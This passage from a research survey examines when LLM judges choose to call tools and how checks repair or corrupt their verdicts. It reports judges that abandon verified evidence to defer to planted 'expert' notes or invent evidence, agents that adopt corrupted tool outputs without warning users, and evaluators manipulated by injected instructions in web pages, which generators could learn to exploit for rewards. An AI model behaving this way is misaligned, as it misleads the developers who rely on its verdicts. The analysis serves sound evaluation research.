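A calibrated threshold can allow for this if the judge is less confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones. But a correction that suits one kind of task may not suit another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier work on judges' confidence hadn't tested whether corrections carry over between kinds of task.

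A model's internal activations may predict whether it needs a tool better than its stated confidence does. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called When2Tool, with tasks at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, and a hard one for a fact about an invented place, which only the tool can supply. They first ran six open models (1.7 to 70 billion parameters) without tools to see which tasks each model failed. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations after it had read a task but before it wrote anything. The classifier predicted the failures with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

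Sun and colleagues' conclusion that models already know when they need a tool is probably too optimistic for evaluators. In many of these tasks, the question itself shows that a tool is needed, because a product of two enormous numbers looks hard and an invented place is unfamiliar. The classifier did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones, since its AUROC within each level was still at least 0.83. But the museum's old opening date looks familiar, and nothing in the question reveals that it has changed.

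### What a tool can settle

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, comes close to testing knowledge of tools in isolation. An AI agent in finance or law has to follow rules made up of separate conditions, or predicates. A program can settle some of these, such as whether a firm disclosed a conflict of interest within three business days, by comparing two dates. Others, such as whether the conflict was "material", take judgement. Rhodes showed models one predicate at a time and asked whether a program could settle it or it needed judgement. The models didn't have to say whether anyone had met the condition, so a model with perfectly calibrated verdicts could still do badly.

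Four models labelled 832 predicates from six sources. On clear cases they agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). On predicates from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Some models over-claimed by calling matters of judgement checkable. Others mostly under-claimed and sent simple arithmetic to a judge.

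The sixth source was the rule set of one deployed credit agent, with 73 predicates. Every model moved towards over-claiming on these predicates, meaning it labelled judgement calls as something a program could settle. The table gives the share of true judgement calls that each model mislabelled this way.

| Model | Regulatory text | Credit agent's rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 71% |
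| Claude Opus | 6% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation (14B) | 41% | 92% |

The last model, which Rhodes added after the main experiment, reasons at length before it answers. It over-claimed more than any of the others, which widened the split. But it is a small open model trained on the output of a larger one, so its results are weak evidence about frontier reasoning models.

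Rhodes attributes the shift to how the agent's rules are written. One rule forbids the agent from setting the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. The agent itself writes this field, so a program that reads it would only repeat the agent's own account, even though the field's name makes the check look like a simple lookup.

A tool-using evaluator that under-claims would skip a tool that would have helped, which lowers $h$. One that over-claims would call a tool whose result can't settle the question, so the repair rate would be low and a wrong verdict may appear confirmed.

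More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. After Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples, the models disagreed much less about the regulatory text. But they were right on only 58% of the 71 predicates where they newly agreed, and calling all of them checkable would have scored 75%. On the credit agent's rules, the share of predicates in dispute stayed at 33%.

Requiring all four models to agree wasn't enough either. All four called 41 of the credit agent's predicates checkable, but were wrong about 7. Rhodes then had a model write the check, and accepted the check only if it read fields the agent can't write, responded to changes in those fields, and gave the same result when the record was reworded. This test rejected 5 of the 7 mistakes, but it accepted only 20 predicates in total, 3 of them wrongly.

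These results rest on very few cases. The over-claim rates for the credit agent come from 24 judgement predicates, so the intervals are about 35 points wide, and the test of written checks used 36 synthetic action records that Rhodes constructed. The agent's rule set lists the grading method for 20 of the 24 predicates as "both", which Rhodes counts as judgement. Counting them as checkable leaves four judgement predicates, of which GPT-4o got three wrong and Opus one. On 53 FINRA rules that a person labelled for comparison, all the models leaned towards under-claiming. So the direction of the error seems to depend heavily on the text, and it's hard to predict which model will be cautious.

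### From doubt to a tool call

A model may have the doubt and the knowledge and still not act on them. With a neutral prompt, the models in When2Tool each made between 2,100 and 4,400 tool calls on 2,250 tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, though it could have solved most of them without tools.

Sun and colleagues then told the models to use tools "only if necessary", much like the instruction to search "when needed" in VERA's prompt. This cut an average of 0.06 calls per task. Telling the models that calls were expensive cut more calls, but accuracy fell by 11 points on hard tasks and 6 on easy ones, even though the models cut fewer calls on the hard tasks.

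Asking a model to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting could lower its accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83% to 48% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. This is partly a formatting failure, but it shows that a model can correctly decide to check and still fail to do so.

The classifier did better. Sun and colleagues used its prediction to write the first sentence of the model's reply, which said either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points. So on these tasks, a good part of the problem was that the model didn't act on the signal when deciding whether to call a tool. This favours designs that read the signal directly and don't rely on the model to act on it.

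Wu and colleagues also let seven models choose when to search in their experiment on describing entities. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows what each model would have scored with the same number of searches on randomly chosen questions.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses for itself | Share searched | Random searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
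| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.81 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.78 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.85 |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so in effect neither chose when to search. A judge that behaved like Mistral would have $h = f = 0$, and one that behaved like Llama would have $h = f = 1$. GPT-OSS-120B chose well, getting almost three quarters of the benefit of searching with 30% of the searches.

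GPT-5.5, the most capable of the seven, gained nothing measurable from its choices. It had less to gain because its descriptions were already good. But Wu and colleagues found that it also searched when it didn't need to and answered from memory when it needed to search.

They also distinguished between needing help and benefiting from a tool. In a run that didn't mention tools, they asked each model whether it knew the answer or needed help. GPT-OSS-120B's searches mostly matched what it had said, while GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it didn't need help. Classifiers trained on the open models' activations were fairly good at predicting whether a model needed help, but much worse at predicting whether the tool would improve the result.

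Mistral's results show why the difference matters. On a set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers, it chose to use a calculator 5% of the time and scored 0.51. When the need classifier decided instead, Mistral used the calculator 43% of the time and its score fell to 0.43. The classifier was meant to select problems that Mistral was likely to get wrong, but Mistral evidently used the calculator badly.

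Benchmarks that fix the correct action in advance can't measure whether a particular model needs a tool, because the correct action is the same for a model that knows the fact and one that doesn't. NVIDIA's When2Call, as *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes it, marks each example with one of four actions: call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that the available tools can't answer. It tests whether a model knows what its tools can do, but only about 12% of the examples call for a direct answer.

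Telling models about their weaknesses doesn't seem to help. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) measured 16 models on questions in eight subjects, then gave them tasks that combined two subjects. On the parts in their weak subjects, the models went ahead without help and got the answer wrong 60% of the time. Showing them their scores made no significant difference. When an outside program used those scores to decide for them whether to go ahead, the rate fell to 14%.

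That fall is less impressive than it looks, because the program stops models from going ahead in their weak subjects and the measure never counts a handed-over case as a failure. The lack of any effect from showing the scores is more informative. (Wang's figures also need some caution. The text gives the highest failure rate without help as 0.937, but the main table has 1.000 for DeepSeek-V3.)

### A model's own mistakes

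In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models gave poor feedback on their own reasoning when they didn't have the correct answers. CRITIC's results without tools suggest the same for factual questions. But neither result shows whether a model lacks the knowledge to see its error or has it and doesn't use it.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these by placing an identical error in one of two positions. Either the user's message contains the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, or the model's own reply does. The "blind spot" is

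$$1 - \frac{P(\text{corrects own error})}{P(\text{corrects user's error})}$$

On average, 14 open models without reasoning training corrected errors in their own replies 64.5% less often than the same errors in a user's message. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of the user's errors would correct about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Appending "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89%, so the models were often able to correct the error.

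These errors were planted, however. Tsui also showed the model errors that models had made naturally, presented as someone else's, and it caught only 4% to 11% of them. This result matters more for judging. A generator's response reaches the evaluator as outside text, which should avoid the blind spot, but if both roles use the same model, the evaluator will probably still miss most of the natural errors.

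The evaluator's unaided verdict is its own text, though, so the blind spot suggests that once it has written that 14 October is correct, it will seldom question this. Before the evaluator writes a verdict, or in a separate call, a developer could ask whether a check is needed.

Part of this has changed with reasoning models. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training data. The median example in ordinary instruction data contained none, while the medians for two large datasets written by reasoning models were 30 and 170 per example. Fine-tuning on only 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also lists reinforcement learning for self-correction among the methods that help in practice. The title of Huang and colleagues' paper therefore no longer holds as a general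 claim.

Reasoning can help a model catch a slip in a calculation, but not a misremembered date, because the model recalls the same date again. Reasoning also doesn't reliably lead a model to seek help. In MIRROR, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate of confident failure without help (0.387), while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, had one of the highest (0.937).

### Asking a second judge

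A second judge might detect errors that an evaluator misses in its own judgments. A system could run both judges and call a tool whenever they disagree, but this works only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on plans for office tasks. Each plan listed software tools to call in order. The judges had no tools themselves. They read the user's request and the descriptions of the available software, then scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, such as whether it used the right tools. A program scored the same plans against a verified solution. A judge's alignment is 100% minus the average distance between its scores and the program's.

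Verma and colleagues report that all six judges reached 77–82% alignment on the vaguest requests with no reference answer to consult, although the judges ranged from a 20-billion-parameter open model to GPT-5.4. In the full results, alignment was 69–73% on plans by the weakest generator and 83–85% on plans by Llama-3.3-70B, but the best and worst judges were at most 4.3 points apart on plans by any one generator. Combining all six judges gave 79.5%, compared with 79.8% for the best judge alone. Letting one judge, QwQ-32B, reason before scoring changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points.

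The prompt may explain part of this. It set full marks as the default score, and a judge that gave full marks to everything would have an alignment equal to the generator's average score. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, alignment rose by at most one point for the three strongest generators, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. So the models' ability to judge isn't the only thing that limits alignment, though changing the prompt made little difference where the plans were good.

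A short calculation, which isn't taken from any of these papers, shows what shared errors do to the recognition rate. Suppose two judges give yes/no verdicts, each is wrong on a share $e$ of them, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. If every disagreement leads to a tool call, then

$$h = (1 - e)(1 - \rho), \qquad f = e(1 - \rho)$$

With $e = 0.2$ and independent errors, disagreement would flag 80% of the first judge's wrong verdicts ($h$) and 20% of its right ones ($f$). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. At that correlation, $h$ would fall to 63% and $f$ to 16%, so disagreement would still be a useful signal.

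Each judge added to a vote helps less than the one before. If every pair of judges has correlation $\rho$, $n$ judges carry about as much information as $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For ten judges, this gives the 3.5 that Hossain and colleagues report. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would carry less information than five independent ones.

An average correlation can also hide a group of cases on which nearly all judges fail together. The 83 confident disagreements with the labels in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* look like such a group. If the labels are right, disagreement with the stronger judges would have given an $h$ of about 1%. The correlation remained when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher tier of model. They suggest several causes, including overly literal reading and a reluctance to give top marks, but they can't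 distinguish between these with their data.

Better judges may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more similar errors when they are individually accurate, come from the same developer, or share a base architecture. As judges improve, they make fewer errors, but another judge is less likely to object to those that remain. A search engine or code interpreter doesn't share the judges' training, so it can find an error that a whole panel has missed.

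### Whether stronger models choose better

The studies measure different abilities, and most of them test models that answer questions or solve tasks, not judges.

| Study | What it measures | Comparison between weaker and stronger models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | Doubt, read from activations | AUROC rises from 0.89 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.96 at 14 billion, then levels off |
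| Sun and colleagues | Acting | The largest model makes more calls on easy tasks than the smallest (1,482 against 864) |
| Wu and colleagues | Doubt, benefit from a tool, and acting | GPT-OSS-120B chooses well, and GPT-5.5 gains nothing by choosing |
| Rhodes | Knowing what a program can settle | No consistent order |
| Wang | Acting on a known weakness | Confident failures in Llama 3.1 fall from 0.79 (8B) to 0.55 (70B), then rise to 0.61 (405B) |
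| Tsui | Noticing an error in its own text | Blind spot of 52% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Verma and colleagues | Accuracy of verdicts without tools | Six judges within 4.3 points of each other on hard requests |

Stronger models are wrong less often, which lowers $e$, but these results give little reason to expect that stronger models have a higher $h$. The comparisons are rough because the models differ in training as well as strength. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the studies of tool calls, is also no longer the most capable one available. A more recent model might be much better at choosing when to check, but showing that would take a comparison like Wu and colleagues', with the model acting as a judge.

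## Does a check, once made, correct the verdict?

Even if an evaluator checked exactly when it needed to, a check would not help if it left the verdict wrong. If the repair rate $r$ is high and the corruption rate $s$ is close to zero, a developer can have the evaluator check everything and lose only time and money. If checks often make right verdicts wrong, it matters much more who chooses the cases to check.

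On factual questions, searching clearly helps on balance. Badshah and colleagues found that it raised accuracy in all 32 combinations of generator, judge and dataset, by 3 to 44 percentage points. But these are net gains, so they are consistent with a wide range of values for $r$ and $s$. When Llama-3.1-8B judged answers from Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, its accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. Searching would produce that result if it repaired 11% of the wrong verdicts and spoiled none of the right ones, or if it repaired every wrong verdict and spoiled half of the right ones. In the first case, choosing when to search could save searches but not raise accuracy further, while in the second, perfect choices would remove every remaining error.

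Larger gains in accuracy narrow the range of possible values for how many verdicts the search corrected and how many it made wrong. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers on PopQA, its accuracy rose from 44% to 88%, so the search must have corrected at least 79% of its wrong verdicts and changed at most 27% of its right ones to wrong.

### Agentic and text-only judges on the same pairs

You et al. compared five agentic judges with three that only read the text, on three benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two responses. The agentic judges were TIR-Judge, VerifiAgent, Themis, Agentic Reward Model, which adds verification modules to a model of human preferences, and Multi-Agent Verification, in which several verifiers each approve or reject one aspect of a response. The three text-only judges were trained to reason before choosing. All figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

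| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIR-Judge 8B | Agentic | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agentic | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agentic | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Agentic | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Agentic | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | Text only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RM-R1 | Text only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
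| RRM | Text only | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |

On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge scored almost ten points higher than the best text-only judge, but the other four agentic judges scored lower than all three text-only judges. On JudgeBench, two text-only judges narrowly beat TIR-Judge.

The table is weak evidence about tools, partly because of where the scores come from. You et al. copied the scores of TIR-Judge and the text-only judges from published papers. They ran released code to get the missing scores, which apparently include those of the other four agentic judges. VerifiAgent and Multi-Agent Verification ran on Qwen3-8B without special training as a judge, so they differ from the text-only judges in training as well as tools. Two of the JudgeBench scores are worse than chance. VerifiAgent was originally designed to check one solution at a time, so it may be poorly suited to choosing between two.

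TIR-Judge's results by subject don't consistently match where tools should help, either. On RM-Bench, it beat the best text-only score by 12 points on code, where an interpreter should help, but also by 11 points on chat, where its training discouraged tool calls. On JudgeBench's mathematics questions, it scored 71.8%, well below RRM's 83.2%, although RRM can't run calculations.

Fixed pairs of responses are also a poor test of whether a judge seeks evidence. Suppose a benchmark contained the museum question, with one response that gives 14 October and another that gives 21 October. A judge that guessed would be right half the time, and would then get the same mark as one that found the museum's page. The benchmark also wouldn't record whether a judge that chose wrongly had failed to search, found only the old press release, or read the right page and ignored it. You et al. note that these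 benchmarks don't isolate the effects of planning, tool use or stopping. A high score may not predict how well the judge picks among new candidate responses, or how well its verdicts train a generator.

### Failures before the evaluator has a useful result

A check can go wrong at the start if the evaluator picks the wrong claim to test. The museum evaluator, for example, confirms the £70 total but never looks up the date. A subtler version of this mistake is to replace the claim that decides the verdict with a related one that a tool can settle.

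*ProofPatch* (2026) shows that a check may add little. Its judge decided whether statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, were faithful to the ordinary-language statements they were meant to express. Lean's proof checker can show that some statements are false or contradictory, which is good evidence of a bad translation. On the strictest standard, it flagged 47 statements, 45 of which were unfaithful. But a statement can be consistent, or even true, and still mean something different from the original. Even on a looser standard, the checker's evidence flagged only 8% of the unfaithful statements.

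Adding this evidence to the judge's prompt left its accuracy about the same (84.0%, compared with 84.5% without it), because the judge had already rejected most of the statements that the checker flagged. When the checker could overrule the judge, it changed seven of nearly 1,500 verdicts and improved five. Even a tool that is almost always right can repair very few verdicts, because $r$ also depends on whether the tool's result is relevant to the judge's errors.

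Even if the evaluator picks the right claim, it may write a poor query. A search for the museum's name and "new exhibition" might return last year's exhibition. Badshah and colleagues list off-topic results as one of four reasons errors survived a search in their experiments. The results were usually off-topic because the question was ambiguous or left something out. Their system searched for the original question word for word, so it couldn't add the missing detail.

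Even a good query may return sources that don't show whether the claim is true, and asking for more results doesn't necessarily help. When Badshah and colleagues raised the number of results from three to nine for one judge, the share of cases it could settle at a 20% error target stayed almost the same on three datasets and fell from 48% to 36% on PopQA.

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. An evaluator that wrote a program to add up the museum tickets but entered one child instead of two would get £61.25 and reject the correct total. A developer can repair an error in one of OpenComputer's fixed verifiers once, but an evaluator that writes a new test for each check can make a new mistake in any of them.

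### Misreading good evidence

An evaluator can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate results. In Badshah and colleagues' experiments, some judges rejected a correct answer because the search results didn't contain the answer's exact words, even though they did contain the relevant fact.

This kind of error is hard to avoid when the verdict takes judgement. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether research ideas were novel. They took the novel ideas from papers that reviewers had praised for originality, and had a weaker model generate the others. In one version of the test, each of the six models also received the abstracts of five related earlier papers. This changed their scores by between −2.0 and +5.2 points, and only one of the six changes was statistically significant.

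Sternlicht and colleagues then read ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. To rule out chance, they used only cases where the judge had given the same verdict three times without the abstracts and the opposite verdict three times with them. In one case, an idea combined two concepts in a way that the reviewers considered novel, and the judge at first agreed. After it received papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing concepts. The papers were accurate and relevant, but they didn't show that anyone had combined the two concepts before.

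Another judge made the opposite mistake. It first correctly described a generated idea as a broad composition of known parts. It then received five abstracts, none of which contained the same combination, and concluded that the idea was novel relative to the related work provided. Five abstracts are a tiny sample of the literature, so the lack of a match was very weak evidence of novelty, and the judge's initial description was a better basis for the verdict.

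A better search might have found the missing papers. To test this, Sternlicht and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol search the web any number of times. It scored 0.78, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the standard five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. An elaborate search therefore doesn't guarantee a good verdict. But the two judges are different models, so the comparison can't show whether searching improved GPT-5.6 Sol's own verdicts.

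### Holding on to the first opinion

An evaluator may also read the evidence correctly but give it too little weight. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers that judges were given for marking. The judges often ignored a new reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. When the swapped reference matched what they had learned, they followed it almost as accurately as the original. So the judges were able to do the task, and they disregarded references because of the conflict with their training. This suggests that search results might not easily change a confident belief in 14 October, since a web page usually carries less authority than an official answer.

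Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested judges that already had all the evidence they needed. The test used 150 claims labeled as having conflicting evidence in AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. The judges could answer that a claim was supported, that it was refuted, that the evidence conflicted, or that there wasn't enough evidence. The prompt explained the "conflicting" option in detail and illustrated it three times. Still, a panel of three judges chose one side on 18.7% of these claims, and four newer models judging alone did so on 21% to 48%.

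One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence included material that refuted the claim for healthy people but qualified this for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel ruled the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96. A confidence threshold would accept that verdict, and a further search wouldn't help because no evidence was missing.

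Xu also asked the judges, in a separate conversation, whether the evidence had two sides. Two of the four gave answers reliable enough to use. These two said the evidence conflicted in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side, and in less than 12% of the cases where picking a side was correct. Much of the problem was therefore in getting from the evidence to the verdict. These rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, and Xu tried to check the "conflicting" ones independently but didn't finish. In the museum case, though, the evaluator should pick a side, because the museum's own page is the more recent and authoritative source.

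### Giving way too easily

A judge that never changed its verdict after a check would have repair and corruption rates of zero. Making the judge more willing to change its verdict raises both rates, unless it can also tell good evidence from bad. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews research in which AI agents adopted corrupted tool outputs more than a third of the time for every tool tested, and rarely warned the user about the conflict. The paper contrasts these agents with the judges that ignored wrong references, and concludes that the task and the form of the signal determine how far a model follows it.

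*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared models' solutions to problems with and without tools, and found that many of the wrong answers that followed a tool call came with reasoning that seemed to support them. Models changed right answers to wrong ones less often when the same misleading clue was presented with less authority. These models were solving problems rather than judging solutions, but an evaluator that reads a search result must also decide whether to change its verdict.

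The most detailed experiment on judges with tools is in *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026). The judges assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task, and could run code, query databases and inspect files to check. Each judge assessed each case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a note in the prompt claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the case and reached the opposite verdict.

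The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the dataset. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the agent anyway in deference to the expert. Brown and colleagues call this pattern over-trust, and they attribute 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful changes to it and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The smaller open models more often stopped investigating too early or invented evidence. (A panel of three models sorted the cases, and Opus 4.7 was one of them, so it helped to classify its own mistakes.)

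These figures show that a judge can make a successful check and then discard the result. They also suggest keeping the unaided verdict out of the prompt for the check, because the evaluator may otherwise defer to it. They are not corruption rates in the sense of the error formula, because the judge used tools both with and without the note. Notes attributed to an earlier LLM judge had a substantial effect, though a smaller one than notes attributed to an expert.

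The Claude judges changed correct verdicts slightly more often when they had taken more steps. Brown and colleagues see this as evidence that the judges used the extra steps to justify the note. Another explanation is that difficult cases take more steps and also leave more room for doubt. The two open models changed correct verdicts less often when they had taken more steps.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note always contradicted the judge's earlier verdict, so the judge should ignore it where that verdict was right (first column below) and follow it where the verdict was wrong (second column).

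| Remedy | Right verdicts that a false note spoiled | Wrong verdicts that a true note corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Written guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second pass that audits "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The judge could only partly tell true notes from false ones. Requiring it to cite evidence barely reduced the harm from false notes and removed about a third of the benefit from true ones. The warning was the most effective remedy, but it mostly made the judge less likely to change its verdict. If a judge is wrong on 20% of cases without notes, adding a contradictory note to every case would raise its error rate to 28.4%, or to 21.6% with the warning.

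### Text written to influence the evaluator

The misleading evidence discussed so far was accidental or planted by researchers. A web page or a response can also contain text that someone wrote to change the verdict, including instructions addressed to the evaluator. The evaluator reads both its own instructions and the evidence as text, and it may confuse one with the other. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that LLM judges can be targets of this kind of manipulation. You and colleagues mention the same risk for judges with access to search engines, databases or programs that run code.

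Instructions hidden in a response can affect any evaluator, but one that searches can also be misled by the web pages it reads. This makes a low average corruption rate less reassuring. Searching might turn only 2% of right verdicts wrong in a test on ordinary questions, but nearly all of them on a subject where someone with a stake in the result can publish pages about it. If developers use the verdicts as training rewards, the generator could also learn to write text that sways the evaluator.

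A developer can limit the damage by passing on only the details the check needs, such as the opening date and the name of the site, instead of the whole page. You et al. recommend restricting what the tools can do and sending a case elsewhere when the evaluator can't settle it safely. These measures don't help if the page states a false date.

### What a proper test would record

To find out where checking fails, a test would have to record, for each case, the model's unaided verdict, whether it chose to check, the tool's result and the final verdict. Comparing these with the correct answer would distinguish failures that look the same in a final score.

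| Unaided verdict | Decision | Tool's result | Final verdict | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | No check | – | Wrong | The evaluator didn't recognise the need |
| Wrong | Check | Shows the right answer | Right | The check repaired the verdict |
| Wrong | Check | Nothing useful | Wrong | The query or the source failed |
| Wrong | Check | Shows the right answer | Wrong | The evaluator misread or overrode the evidence |
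| Right | Check | Misleading | Wrong | Bad evidence spoiled the verdict |
| Right | Check | Shows the right answer | Wrong | The evaluator spoiled the verdict itself |

The third and fourth rows both lower $r$, but only the third is a fault in the evidence, so a better search engine would help only with that one. The last two rows both raise $s$, and again only the first of the two is a fault in the evidence.

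The test would need a run in which the evaluator checks every case. It would also need repeated runs without tools, because an evaluator can change its verdict by chance. If it reversed 4% of its correct verdicts between two identical runs, a tool that had no effect would appear to corrupt about 4% of them.

No study of a judge that chooses its own checks seems to have reported all four records: the judge's unaided verdict, its decision whether to check, what the check found, and the final verdict. Wu and colleagues made the necessary runs, but their models weren't acting as judges. Brown and colleagues recorded what their judges found and concluded, but told them to investigate every case, so the judges gave no unaided verdict and didn't decide whether to check.

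Badshah and colleagues come closest, since they ran every calibration case both with and without search, and their system uses a threshold to decide when to check. They published the accuracy before and after searching, but not how many verdicts changed in each direction. Counting those changes would give $h$, $f$, $r$ and $s$ for their system without any new runs.

Working out whether a wrong verdict came from bad evidence or from the judge misreading the evidence would take more work, because someone has to read each set of results and decide what an attentive judge should have concluded. A language model could do this much faster than a person, but it might misread the results in the same way the judge did.
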